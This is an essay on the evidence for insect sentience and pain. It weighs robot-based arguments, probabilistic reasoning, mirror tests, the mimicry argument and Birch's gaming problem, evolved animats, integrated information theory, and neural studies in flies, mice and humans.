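Adamo (2016), in *Do insects feel pain?*, draws on philosophy, insect biology, robotics and evolutionary theory, and concludes that the evidence for pain in insects is weak. One of her reasons is that some robots behave more like a person in pain than insects do, yet hardly anyone thinks the robots are in pain. In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

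1. A simple robot can show a certain behaviour, such as guarding a damaged limb.
2. The robot feels nothing.
3. So the behaviour doesn't require feeling.
4. So the behaviour is no evidence that an insect feels anything.

Adamo doesn't take the last step, since weak evidence is still evidence, but others do. Elwood (2020), in *Do arthropods respond to noxious stimuli purely by reflex?*, says that people often use robots to argue that arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, don't feel pain. But the last step doesn't follow from the one before it. Fever, for example, is evidence of influenza even though it has other causes.

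### What the robots do

*Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (Adamo, 2019) describes several examples. Parisi and Petrosino programmed a robot with two goals, feeding and survival. When an artificial predator was near, the robot took only high-quality food, though it normally accepted poorer food too. Ames and colleagues programmed a robotic rat to register "discomfort" when it was wet. It then learned to solve the Morris water maze, in which a rat has to find a platform just under the surface of a pool. The robot's reward was the end of the discomfort. In the video game *Fallout 4*, injured characters limp and guard their wounds.

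Some of these examples resemble insect behaviour less than they seem to. Adamo compares the robot that refused poor food with honeybees that were more likely to reject ambiguous signals after Bateson and colleagues had shaken them. The robot was trading off food against danger while the predator was there, whereas the bees judged signals differently after the shaking was over. The game's characters limp because somebody programmed them to, and the limp doesn't protect a real leg.

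An engineer could probably copy the bees more closely, since some of the other robots Adamo cites have artificial emotions with long-lasting effects. But each of her robots does only one or two such things, while a single hermit crab weighs a shock against the quality of its shell, grooms the place where it was shocked, and is still more eager than usual to change shells many hours later. One robot that did all of this with a simple mechanism would support Adamo's argument much better than three robots that each did one part.

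Adamo's best example is a cockroach's leg rather than a robot. Dogs that have received inescapable shocks are later slow to learn that they can avoid a shock by jumping over a barrier. Psychologists call this learned helplessness and have used it as a model of depression. Adamo reports that the cockroach's leg can show something similar when it is connected only to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons in the thorax. She says that either those neurons can be depressed or learned helplessness can occur without any subjective experience. Because the leg evolved, nobody can object that an engineer designed it to look helpless.

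### How sure are we that the robots feel nothing?

People are confident that a robotic rat feels nothing because they know how it works. Its "discomfort" is a quantity in a program that its designers could just as well have called "wetness". But human behaviour has physical explanations too, so knowing the mechanism rules out feeling only if we also have some idea of which mechanisms involve feeling.

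Saying that robots are made of the wrong material isn't enough to rule out their sentience. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues that the universe probably contains many intelligent species with very different chemistries, and that some of them are conscious. If so, consciousness doesn't depend on one material, and the case against the robotic rat's sentience has to rest on how the rat is organised.

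That case is still strong for the machines on Adamo's list, which are so simple, and so unlike anything we have reason to think conscious, that few people will dispute it. It becomes weaker if someone tries to improve the argument by building a robot more like an insect. We can learn little about crickets from a crude robot that almost certainly feels nothing. We could learn a great deal from one with the same circuits as a cricket, but anyone who thinks crickets may feel pain should then think the robot may feel it too. The argument works best with a robot similar enough to the insect to be relevant but different enough that we can be confident it feels nothing.

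### Putting numbers on it

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what a robot can change. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that crickets can feel pain, and that a cricket has an 80% chance of guarding an injury if they can and a 20% chance if they can't. You then see a cricket guard an injury. Because this behaviour is four times as likely if crickets feel pain, your odds that they do rise from 30 to 70 to 120 to 70, which is a probability of 120/190, or about 63%.

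Now suppose that work on robots persuades you that even a cricket without feelings would have a 62% chance of guarding the injury. The behaviour is then only about 1.3 times as likely in a cricket with feelings as in one without. The odds that the cricket has feelings become 39 to 70, which is a probability of about 0.36, only slightly higher than the 0.30 you started with.

But the behaviour has still changed your mind a little. For it to be no evidence, it would have to be exactly as likely without feeling as with it, and a robot can't show that. A robot directly shows only that the chance of the behaviour without feeling is more than zero, which somebody who put that chance at 20% already knew. To raise the figure from 20% towards 62%, the robot has to show that an *evolved animal* could easily produce the behaviour without feeling. The cockroach's leg shows this for learned helplessness.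 A robot with a small circuit, of a kind that an insect might have, gives some support for it. The limping characters in *Fallout 4* give none, because a programmer can make a character do anything.

Weak signs can also add up. If a cricket shows five signs of pain, and each is 1.3 times as likely in an animal that feels as in one that doesn't, the combined ratio is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, and the probability that the cricket feels rises from 0.30 to about 0.61. This calculation requires the signs to be independent of one another, both among crickets that feel and among crickets that don't. If a single simple mechanism tends to produce all five, the other four add very little evidence after the first. This is another reason one robot that showed all the signs would be more informative than several that showed one each.

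Some insect behaviour seems to be evidence against pain. Adamo points out that many adult insects walk on damaged legs, and that some go on eating while something else eats them. Injured cockroaches and Mormon crickets will eat their own internal organs. Someone who thinks that guarding a wound is no evidence of pain can't treat failing to guard it as evidence against pain, because if an observation doesn't change the probability, its absence doesn't either. Adamo's more moderate position is consistent, however. With the figures of 80% and 62%, observing that a cricket *doesn't* guard its injury lowers the probability from 0.30 to about 0.18, a bigger change than observing that it does.

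Elwood doubts that such cases show much about pain in general. A male praying mantis may go on mating while the female eats his head. He doesn't show even the reflexes that damage normally triggers, which suggests that his whole response to injury is switched off. But if a female attacks before courtship begins, the male pushes and waves his legs vigorously. Elwood compares the mating male to a person in a contact sport who doesn't react to an injury, and suggests that the mantis gives up safety for the chance to have offspring. So the lack of response may reflect the circumstances of mating rather than what mantises can feel.

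### What a feeling would cost

Adamo tries to connect robots to evolved animals by considering how much energy brains need. Neurons use a lot of energy, and a fruit fly's brain has only about 100,000 of them. If feeling pain took just 100 extra neurons, the fly's brain would use 0.1% more energy, probably leaving less for other things, such as reproduction. As a proportion of the brain's total energy use, an extra neuron adds about a million times as much in a fly as in a human. Robots show that fairly simple circuits can produce flexible behaviour without feeling, so if insects can do the same, natural selection should favour the circuit that uses less energy.

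This would close the gap if evolution could add or omit feeling separately, but feeling may come with certain kinds of processing. If the neurons that weigh heat against sugar in a bee's brain also produce an unpleasant experience in doing so, natural selection could not save resources by removing the experience and keeping the processing. Adamo allows that circuits can share neurons, but she thinks feeling would still need additional wiring. That is plausible if pain requires a large network, as it seems to in humans, though she acknowledges that nobody knows the minimum size.

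A function that is simple to engineer in a robot may still take many neurons in an animal. A computer can easily add two numbers and store the result for a week, but a brain may need a lot of tissue to do it reliably.

The reasoning would also apply to more animals than Adamo intends. The robotic rat solved the same maze as a real rat, so if evolution favors circuits that use fewer resources, it should have given rats the unfeeling one. But Adamo thinks that mammals do feel pain, because they have brain networks like those that produce it in humans. Anatomy therefore settles the question for rats, whatever the robot can do, and the same could be true of insects.

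Elwood (2016), in *Might insects experience pain?*, suggests that pain may benefit animals by making harmful events stand out, so that they quickly learn to avoid them. He thinks such fast learning would be less likely with nociception alone. The robotic rat is a fair objection, since it learned from a signal that presumably didn't hurt, which shows that learning doesn't have to depend on pain. But because the robot was built by hand, it can't show whether fast learning evolves more easily with pain or without it.

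### A tortoise at the mirror

Robots have also imitated the much more impressive behaviour of animals that pass the mirror test. In this test, a researcher puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can see it only in a mirror, and the animal passes if it uses the mirror to find the mark on itself. Chimpanzees and elephants are among the animals that have passed, though many individuals fail. As Conscious Robots' *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* points out, this is a test of self-recognition and not of consciousness in general, so a dog that ignores its reflection can still feel pain.

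In the late 1940s, Grey Walter noticed that his robot tortoises behaved strangely in front of mirrors. He explained in a 1950 article, reproduced in *W. Grey Walter's Tortoises*, that each tortoise had a small lamp on its head that went off whenever its photocell received enough light. At a mirror, the lamp's reflection was enough to switch it off, which removed the reflection, so the lamp came on again. The tortoise flickered and jigged about, and Walter wrote that in an animal this "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness".

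The best-known photograph of the dance may not show this. Elsie, the tortoise in it, was carrying a candle so that a long exposure would record her path. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* says in a caption that she was probably responding to the candlelight instead of her own lamp. Either way, she had one light sensor and no information about her appearance, so she couldn't have passed the mark test. The dance shows that an unusual reaction to a mirror is very poor evidence of self-recognition. This is a good reason to use the mark test, and it doesn't weaken the evidence from animals that find the mark.

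Later robots are more of a challenge. Most compare their own movements with what they see. If a robot decides at random, once a second, whether to move its arm or keep it still, its reflection will match every time. Another robot moving at random would match ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries (1/2¹⁰). Once a robot has identified its reflection, it can compare the image with a stored picture of its body and look for a mark. Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* reports that Nico, a robot built by a team at Yale University, was part of an attempt to pass the test.

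Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *Robot passes the mirror test*, used a different method. Their robot turns its sensor signals into symbols and talks to itself about them until it infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself. The program is based on psychological research into inner speech. Roboticists had mostly ignored inner speech, according to Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020) in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*.

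This robot passes the mirror test by talking to itself, which is almost certainly not how chimpanzees pass, since they have no language. They could more plausibly pass by matching their movements to an image. If they do, passing doesn't require them to think about themselves as people do, and it isn't strong evidence that they have any special kind of inner experience.

The test may still detect something even if a robot can pass it by matching. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *yale creates first self aware robot* argued that a robot which learned to recognise itself in this way would have a model of itself "in a meaningful and important way", though it wouldn't represent itself as having emotions. That seems right. The robot's success suggests that self-recognition might consist of this kind of matching, and a chimpanzee that does the same thing does recognise itself.

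The robots and chimpanzees also pass the mirror test for different reasons. Programmers built these robots to recognise themselves in mirrors, so the robots could have passed with a trick that was useless for anything else. Chimpanzees' ancestors hardly ever saw a clear reflection, and evolution can't have selected them for passing a test that psychologists invented in the twentieth century. Their success must come from some more general ability, though it could still be a modest one. Elwood notes that both insects and vertebrates can tell changes in their surroundings from changes that their own movements cause, and matching oneself to a reflection may be an extension of that.

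### Relatives, and machines that copy us

One reply to Adamo is that insects, unlike robots, are related to us. A dog's nervous system and ours come from the same ancestors, so it is reasonable to expect a dog's yelp to have the same kind of cause as ours. Insects are much more distant relatives. We share neurons and some chemical signals with them, but our last common ancestor may not have felt anything, so if insects feel, feeling may have evolved in them separately.

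Even so, ancestry can affect how likely we think a cricket or a robot is to feel before we see its behaviour, so equally strong evidence can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose you give a cricket a 30% chance of feeling and a robot a 1% chance, and each then does something that you consider four times as likely in a feeling creature as in an unfeeling one. The cricket's probability rises to 63%, and the robot's to about 4%.

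Dental students practise on robotic heads that react to clumsy treatment as a patient in pain would. Elwood agrees that the heads feel nothing, but replies that this tells us little about insects, because engineers designed the heads to mimic people, while natural selection shaped the insects. He adds that he can't imagine what an insect would gain by behaving as if it were in pain when it wasn't.

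That last remark isn't convincing, because a cricket that looks after a burned antenna may prevent further damage whether or not the antenna hurts. Elwood also defines pain in a way that would weaken his case. He describes it as a non-reflexive response to a potentially tissue-damaging stimulus that changes future behaviour, and says this avoids the problem of detecting feelings. But a robot that learns to avoid damage meets the same definition, except that it has no tissue. His claim that the heads and the insects behave as they do for different reasons is more convincing.

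Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain why this difference matters using the viceroy butterfly, which in the standard account evolved to look like the poisonous monarch because predators avoid monarchs. The monarch's colours are good evidence that it is poisonous, but the viceroy's colours are not, because we can explain them by how predators react to the resemblance, whether or not the viceroy is poisonous.

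Schwitzgebel and Pober call a machine a "consciousness mimic" if it has features that suggest consciousness, and these are best explained as copies of another system's features, made for an audience that takes them as signs of consciousness. A toy that says "hello" is a simple case, and they think large language models are a complicated one. The dental head fits the description. Its reactions copy those of patients, for students who know what such reactions normally mean, so they would be there whether or not the head felt anything. This is a defeater, like learning that your groaning neighbour is rehearsing a play. It removes a reason to think the head is in pain, but doesn't show that it isn't.

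Without a defeater of this kind, Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should assume that a creature is conscious if it pursues complex goals and is capable of complex communication and cooperation. They are mainly thinking of aliens. If thousands of species in the universe behave in such sophisticated ways, it would be remarkable luck if only a few were conscious and we were among them. The assumption doesn't apply to a robot that mimics us, even if it behaves exactly like an alien that we should assume is conscious.

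This doesn't establish that bees feel. When Schwitzgebel and Pober extend the argument to simpler creatures, they say only that if some kind of animal on Earth is conscious, we should expect equally complex alien animals to be conscious too. But their account shows why a mimic isn't good evidence against insect sentience. A bird that can't tell viceroys from monarchs has reason to be unsure about every orange butterfly. We can easily tell a cricket from a dental robot, and the cricket's behaviour isn't a copy of ours.

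Jonathan Birch has a related worry about artificial systems, which he calls the gaming problem. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human data can reproduce the signs of feeling because the data included people's descriptions of their feelings. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention that Birch and Kristin Andrews warned in 2023 against attributing sentience too readily to systems designed to mimic human responses. When such a system behaves as if it were in pain, its behavior is weaker evidence of feeling the more it has learned about how people in pain behave.

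Something similar can happen without training data. An engineer who had read the eight criteria from Birch's review could design a robot to meet several of them by giving it damage sensors, a central processor that combines their signals, and a preference for places where a "painkiller" turns the signals down.

### An animat that nobody taught

Not every animat copies people. Wilson's asterisk learned from rewards, and artificial evolution has produced robots whose circuits no engineer designed. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that their argument would not apply to machines that learned mainly by engaging with the world and succeeding or failing at real goals. In slides for an earlier talk, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say a machine that started as a mimic and then evolved independently would be an intermediate case.

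An animat that evolved or learned without human data can therefore escape both the mimicry argument and the gaming problem, as long as nobody rewarded it for looking as though it had feelings. Its behaviour then can't be dismissed on those grounds, but not all of it is evidence of sentience. Neither objection applies to the asterisk, for example, and nothing it does suggests that it feels.

A more interesting case would be a population of simulated creatures whose bodies can be damaged. They reproduce according to how well they survive and find food, and the programmer never rewards them for guarding wounds or seeking out a painkiller. If some of them did both after many generations, they would be better candidates for feeling than any robot on Adamo's list, because nobody had programmed them to behave that way.

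But the same result could also be the best evidence yet for Adamo's view. If we are confident that the simulated creatures feel nothing, their behaviour shows that evolution can produce the signs of pain without pain. It would even give us a rough way to estimate how easily. Suppose the programmer ran the experiment 100 times, and wound-guarding appeared in 62 of the runs. That would be a reason to use a figure of around 62%, instead of 20%, for the chance that a cricket without feelings would guard its wounds. If it appeared in only two runs, the behaviour would look like much better evidence. (Real evolution had far more time and different materials, so the estimate would be very rough.)

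What we should conclude depends on how sure we were at the start that the creatures felt nothing. Watching them guard more wounds wouldn't settle the question, so we would have to look at what had evolved inside them or find an ability more closely connected with feeling.

### Unlimited associative learning

One proposal for such an ability comes from Zohar Bronfman, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, suggest that consciousness arose together with a kind of learning that they call unlimited associative learning. (They use "sentience" for any conscious sensory experience, including seeing and smelling, and not only for experiences that feel good or bad.)

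Many animals can learn a simple association, such as that a touch on one side comes before a shock. An animal with unlimited associative learning can learn to value almost any new combination of things it senses or does, and can then use what it has learned to learn something else. A bee might learn that flowers that are blue, round and lemon-scented contain sugar, although flowers with only one of these features often don't. If it then learns that a landmark leads to those flowers, it comes to value the landmark too.

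Jablonka (2017) explains that the learning is "unlimited" in the sense that an animal could form far more associations than it will in its lifetime. If a bee can notice 20 features, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million. A bee that learned a new one every minute, day and night, would need about two years to learn them all, but a worker bee usually lives for only a few weeks in summer.

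According to Jablonka, this requires an animal to combine features into a single pattern, in several stages, and to correct its predictions when they are wrong. The animal also needs a memory that can store and retrieve these patterns, and a system of evaluation that can mark any pattern as good or bad, including one that neither the animal nor its ancestors ever met. The theory's supporters think that these processes have to exchange information through a central hub, much like the broadcast in global workspace theory, and that a brain organised in this way is enough for experience.

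By this standard, the robotic rat's achievement is limited. Its designers decided in advance that being wet was bad, and learning the position of one platform doesn't require the robot to assign value to new patterns of every kind. Guarding a wound also isn't especially important, because an animal can do that with a local circuit. So most of the robots on Adamo's list have no bearing on this marker.

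In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?* (2021), Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka say that a major obstacle to building a conscious robot was engineers' failure to build a machine that can learn in any domain. Such a machine would need the organisation behind unlimited associative learning. It would also have to be highly sensitive to its environment and have some ultimate value, such as its own persistence, that gives all its learning a common purpose. They suggest that it may have to be made of soft materials, which respond to a wide range of conditions, and that its body and behaviour may have to develop together in stages. Man and Damasio proposed a similar robot, with a vulnerable body of its own to look after.

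Artificial intelligence has become far more general since 2021, but the most general systems learned from enormous amounts of human text, so the gaming problem makes their abilities hard to interpret. A robot that learned about the world through its own body, with its continued existence at stake, would avoid that problem.

Adamo's argument helps to expose a weakness in the proposal. Even if unlimited associative learning and consciousness appeared together in animal evolution, an engineer might be able to build a machine with the learning but without the consciousness, as engineers have built flying machines without feathers. The absence of such learning also would not show that an animal feels nothing, because an animal might feel a simple kind of pain and be able to learn very little from it.

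If somebody built this robot, a sceptic could use it to argue that even unlimited associative learning is no evidence of feeling in bees. That argument would again need the premise that the robot feels nothing, which is easy to accept for a video game character but would be much harder to defend for a soft-bodied machine that could learn to fear almost anything and would cease to exist if it learned too slowly.

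## What the inside of a nervous system can show

In 2013 Perry and Barron trained honeybees to tell visual patterns apart, rewarding correct choices and giving bitter quinine for wrong ones. Bees could also leave without choosing, and they tended to do so on the trials they were most likely to fail, which improved their overall performance. When other animals do this, some researchers conclude that the animals know how sure they are. But Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, explain that a bee may leave whenever the two patterns attract it equally, without representing its own uncertainty.

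A bee that knew it was unsure could behave identically to one that left by default, so we would have to study their neurons to tell them apart. The same is true of simulated creatures that evolve to guard their wounds.

Looking inside can also be misleading. *The Neuroethological Paradox of Animal Consciousness* (Gutfreund, 2017) describes a paradox in which the better we understand an animal's brain, the less likely it seems that the animal is conscious. Once we can trace how a bee's neurons make it leave, we don't need a feeling to explain why it left. But as with the robotic rat, a known mechanism counts against feeling only if we have some idea of which mechanisms involve feeling.

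### Two animats with the same score

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two artificial animals that perform equally well but differ internally. They live in a simulated grid of 16 by 36 squares whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat can move one square sideways at each step. It has to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide.

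The animat has two sensors, and each switches on when a block is above it at any height. A single reading doesn't show how wide the block is or which way it is drifting, because a narrow block and the edge of a wide one can produce the same reading. The animat therefore has to combine readings from several moments.

Its controller is a network of at most eight elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Each element is either on or off, and a fixed rule determines its next state from the elements that feed it. Albantakis and her colleagues started 50 separate populations with no connections, then evolved them for 60,000 generations through mutation and selection for the animats that dealt correctly with the most blocks. Thirteen populations produced animats that never made a mistake.

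Six of these 13 animats evolved feedback, so some of their elements could influence each other. In the other seven, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors. Albantakis takes one animat of each kind and asks whether either has goals.

The description "trying to catch narrow blocks" fits both animats' behaviour perfectly, but only because the researchers used that rule to select them. Albantakis wants to know whether the goal means anything to the animat itself, so she considers how much information about the blocks its controller contains. One measure is R = H(E:M|S), the information that the controller's internal state M shares with the environment's state E beyond what the current sensor readings S already provide.

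Suppose half the blocks are wide and half are narrow, and the current sensor readings don't show which kind is falling. If a hidden element is always on for wide blocks and off for narrow ones, R is 1 bit. If the element's state is unrelated to the block's width, R is 0. A camera also has an R of 0, because its picture contains nothing beyond its current input. In a similar block-catching task, animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, so they did the task with very little stored information about the blocks.

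Even a high score wouldn't show that the information means anything to the animat. A researcher chose the categories "wide" and "narrow" and then found an element that matched them. If that element sends no signals to the rest of the controller, it has no effect on what the animat does, even though the researcher can read the block's width from it. Albantakis therefore examines how the elements affect each other.

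### Integrated information

For this she uses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), is roughly how much information a system loses when you divide it at its weakest point.

Suppose two elements, A and B, copy each other at every step. If A is on and B is off, at the next step A will be off and B will be on. The present state determines which of four possible states comes next, which is 2 bits of information. If you cut the wire from B to A and set A by tossing a coin instead, you can still predict B but not A, so only 1 bit is left. Cutting the other wire also loses 1 bit. Since every way of dividing the pair loses information, Φ in this simplified version is 1 bit.

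In a one-way chain, a sensor sets A, and B copies A. Cutting the wire from A to B would lose 1 bit, but blocking influence from B to A loses nothing, because B has no influence on A. Φ depends on the cut that loses the least, so it is 0. The full calculation also includes past states and groups of elements, and measures the loss in a more complicated way, but Φ is still 0 for a purely one-way network.

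In Albantakis's animats, neither controller is integrated as a whole, because the sensors receive nothing from the other elements and the motors send nothing back. But in the controller with feedback, two hidden elements influence each other and form a small unit with Φ above 0. Albantakis regards this unit as a separate entity with its own boundary. The one-way controller is only "a cascade of switches", and any boundary we draw around part of it is arbitrary.

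She concludes that we need to know what a system is to find out whether a goal matters to it, and that its performance won't tell us. The one-way animat has no unified self for a goal to belong to. She doesn't claim that the other animat has goals either, since its two elements could at best register distinctions like "same" and "different". She thinks genuine goals would need an enormous number of mechanisms.

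This kind of integration differs from the organisational closure that enactivists require. The two hidden elements affect each other's states, but neither keeps the other in existence, and nothing happens to them if the animat misses a block. An enactivist could accept everything Albantakis says about Φ and still deny that her integrated animat has any stake in what it does.

Her results also bear on Adamo's argument that an insect would need extra neurons to feel. In the simple task, feedback had no obvious advantage. In a harder one, where the animats had to catch blocks of widths 3 and 6 and avoid those of widths 4 and 5, they evolved more integrated controllers. A network without feedback could in principle do the same task, but it would need more elements. If experience comes with integration, evolution could produce experience as a by-product of using fewer neurons.

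### From integration to experience

Tononi's theory identifies consciousness with integrated information (Φ), but Albantakis's comparison doesn't test this claim. The theory is about physical causes, so the Φ of a simulated network isn't the Φ of the computer that runs it. Even someone who accepts the theory would have no reason to think the animat has experiences until its controller was built out of real switches.

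The main objection to inferring consciousness from Φ is that the inference seems hard to check. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that any network with feedback can have a double without feedback that, for a limited time, gives the same responses to the same inputs. Suppose an engineer made such a double of your brain. It would say "I see red" whenever you did. The theory implies that you are conscious and the double isn't, but scientists test theories of consciousness mainly by comparing brains with what people report, and here the reports would be the same.

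Defenders reply that we can test the theory on ordinary people, for example by comparing their brains when they are awake and under anaesthesia. If it passes these tests, we may have reason to trust it in unusual cases. Scientists often reason like this, but human brains change in many ways when people lose consciousness. A theory based on a different change could fit the same results and imply a different answer about the double.

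The theory also has implications that few people will accept. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough arrangement of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain without doing anything intelligent. Tononi replied that even a simple grid could be conscious. Without an independent test of consciousness in grids, it's reasonable to lean towards treating this as a reason to reject the theory rather than as a surprising discovery.

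### Flies under anaesthesia

Angus Leung, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues applied the theory to real insects in 2021. They used recordings from a row of electrodes across the brain of each of 13 fruit flies, taken while the flies were awake and again under the anaesthetic isoflurane. They coded each channel's signal as high or low, then estimated how much the channels in each group of four constrained one another's past and future states.

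The brains of awake flies showed rich patterns of integrated interaction that a purely one-way network can't produce. Under anaesthesia, these patterns collapsed into isolated clusters. The detailed pattern was a better guide to whether a fly was awake than Φ alone, although Φ is usually treated as the main measure in integrated information theory.

The result is good evidence that an insect's brain is more than a set of one-way reflexes, but it isn't direct evidence that flies are conscious. The researchers compared awake flies with anaesthetised ones, and flies can't report what they experience. An anaesthetic could stop the parts of a fly's brain from working together even if awake flies feel nothing.

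The numbers are also only estimates of integrated information. Each channel picked up the combined activity of many neurons, and the researchers worked from the brain's own activity instead of putting it into every possible state and seeing what followed. As Albantakis notes, observed correlations can hide or exaggerate what a mechanism does. She could avoid this problem because her controllers have at most eight elements and she knew the rule for each.

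### The same structure or the same job

Another way to use neural evidence is to find the part of the human brain that makes experience possible and look for something like it in other animals. In 2016 Barron and Klein did this for insects. Hill (2016), in *Insects*, sets out their main argument like this:

1. Certain kinds of activity in the midbrain are sufficient for experience in humans and other vertebrates.
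2. Insect brains work like the vertebrate midbrain in every way that matters for experience.
3. So insects probably have experiences.

The first premise comes from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who gives a particularly important role to the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain. The midbrain lies beneath the cortex and evolved much earlier. As Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Barron and Klein think the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, plays the same role. Both structures use several senses to model the moving animal in its surroundings, and both send signals to the systems that control movement.

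A part of one animal can correspond to a part of another by descent or by function. A bat's wing and a human arm correspond by descent, because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor, although only the wing is for flying. A bat's wing and a fly's wing do the same job, but they evolved separately and are built differently. A mouse's midbrain corresponds to ours by descent. For Barron and Klein's argument to work, the central complex only has to correspond to the midbrain by function.

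Common descent gives us a reason to expect similarities we haven't checked. If a mouse's midbrain shares twenty known features with ours, it probably shares others too, possibly including whichever one matters for experience. If two structures do the same job without common descent, we can be confident only that they share the features the job requires. For example, a fly's wing has no bones, which nobody could have learned by watching it fly. So Barron and Klein have to show that experience depends on the job itself.

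### What the critics say

Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016), in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*, question whether the midbrain is sufficient for experience and whether it combines the senses into a representation that drives behaviour. A midbrain can't be enough if humans need a cortex for experience, which a later critique, *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, maintains is the consensus in neuroscience.

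Hill objects that most of Merker's evidence suggests only that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness in humans, not that it is sufficient. Interfering with the midbrain can suspend consciousness, but removing a fuse also turns off a lamp, and a fuse can't produce light by itself. To show that the midbrain is sufficient, Merker needs evidence that people with little or no cortex can be conscious.

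He points to children who have lost nearly all of their cortex to a condition that fills the skull with fluid. They turn towards objects, follow them with their eyes and show emotions. Hill replies that people with blindsight can also follow objects they say they can't see. He thinks the children's emotional displays may express unconscious needs, and that infants' displays can be explained in the same way. His point about tracking is strong, but his point about emotions implies more than most people would accept, because if a baby's crying is no evidence that it feels anything, very little behaviour will count as evidence.

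Hill also doubts that the midbrain alone combines the senses. Magnetic stimulation of one part of the human cortex can interfere with how people combine sight and touch. Bees evaluate things, plan and make decisions in some sense, but he doubts that they do so in the complex ways that conscious experience supports in humans.

In *Subjective experience in insects*, Adamo (2016) objects that Barron and Klein define experience so liberally that some modern robots might have it. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, maps a flat, tracks its own position on the map and drives to its charger when its battery is low, so it has a crude model of itself moving through its surroundings. Either the vacuum cleaner has experiences or this kind of model isn't sufficient for experience.

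Cruse and Schilling (2016) worked on a network for controlling a walking robot. Once they had given it certain properties, they thought there was a strong case that it had some access consciousness, in which information is available for controlling what a system does. They saw no such case for phenomenal consciousness, because nobody knows which neural activity produces it, even in humans.

### Klein and Barron's answer

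Klein and Barron reply that they are talking about the capacity to have any experience at all, not the contents of experience. They accept that the human cortex shapes those contents, so they aren't surprised that damage to the visual cortex removes visual experiences. They are impressed that the capacity itself survives a great deal of damage to the cortex but is very sensitive to damage below it.

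Klein and Barron also discuss a study of people waking up from anaesthesia. Allen-Hermanson had pointed out that, according to the study, some cortical activity was necessary. They reply that, according to the study, only *minimal* activity was necessary, nearly all of it in the anterior cingulate cortex. Damage to this area on both sides can leave a patient silent and motionless, but substantial evidence suggests such patients are still conscious.

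Even if humans need a cortex to feel, insects might not. Mallatt and Feinberg suggest that once the cortex had evolved in mammals, it took over functions that older parts of the brain used to perform. An animal that has lost its cortex is therefore different from one whose ancestors never had one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks insects can't feel simply because they have no cortex. But it also weakens the case based on humans, because if our midbrain has lost some of its functions to the cortex, we can learn less from it about what a midbrain can do alone.

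In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects*, Key (2016) argues that a conscious nervous system must contain networks that represent its own sensory processing. Klein and Barron answer that whether insects meet this condition depends on what counts as a representation of processing. Neurons in an insect's brain produce statistical summaries of what its senses detect, and other circuits feed signals from the brain's integrating centres back to the areas that first process smells and sights. Insects meet Key's condition if these count, and otherwise Key needs to explain what is missing.

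Most generally, the critics object that we shouldn't assume experience when a simpler explanation will do. Klein and Barron reply that the critics are assuming experience is advanced, and that if it is old and widespread, explaining behaviour without it isn't necessarily simpler. Klein and Barron also say that if insects are conscious at all, they obviously feel pain in the basic sense of a sensation that protects the body, just as they feel hunger. This isn't obvious, since a creature could have experiences without any of them being painful.

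The vacuum cleaner is still the hardest case for Klein and Barron. They say that the function that matters should be closely tied to the biological problems it evolved to solve, which would exclude the vacuum cleaner. But they also say that insects and humans can't differ in their capacity for experience if their processing is fundamentally the same. If processing is what matters, a machine that works the same way should have that capacity too, whatever its history. They can avoid this by describing the function in enough detail that the vacuum cleaner lacks it, but then somebody has to check whether the bee still has it. They agree that this requires much better models of how insect and vertebrate brains work.

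### A puff of air

Mammals are easier to compare with one another because their brains share so much by descent. In a 2025 study, Isaac Kauvar, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues gave mice and humans the same mildly unpleasant stimulus, puffs of air to the eye, and recorded from many parts of the brain in both species. The humans were patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

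A puff of air to the eye makes mice and people blink by reflex. Both also tend to keep their eyes partly closed afterwards, and the people said the puffs were unpleasant. In both species, a fast signal spread across the brain, followed by a slower pattern of activity that persisted. The researchers then gave them ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from what is happening to them. It left the fast signal and the blink largely intact but cut short the persistent activity. Mice and people protected their eyes less, and the people found the puffs less unpleasant.

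This is stronger evidence about feeling than the fly study, because some of the subjects could say what they felt. In humans, the persistent activity and the unpleasantness decreased together. Mice have the same sequence in related brain structures, and it responds to the same drug, so it's reasonable to think that the puffs bother them too. But in mice the researchers measured brain activity and eye movements, not unpleasantness. Ketamine also has many effects, so the persistent activity may accompany the feeling without producing it.

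The study also complicates the idea that broadcasting a signal across the brain is enough to make it felt. Under ketamine, a fast broadcast remained, but much of the unpleasantness disappeared. A supporter of global workspace theory could reply that the broadcast has to last longer, or that people on ketamine still felt the puff but minded it less.

None of this is easy to apply to bees. Researchers could look for brief and persistent responses to harm in a bee's brain, but many systems have after-effects, so they would need a reason to think that persistence matters in a brain without the structures that mice and humans share.

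### Starting with humans

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should develop a theory of human consciousness before asking which of its features apply to which animals. Rosenthal defends this approach in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*. He argues that we know what "conscious" refers to only from our own case, so people who don't start there will apply the word to whatever strikes them as conscious. He also thinks behaviour can show that an animal perceives or wants something, but not whether it does so consciously.

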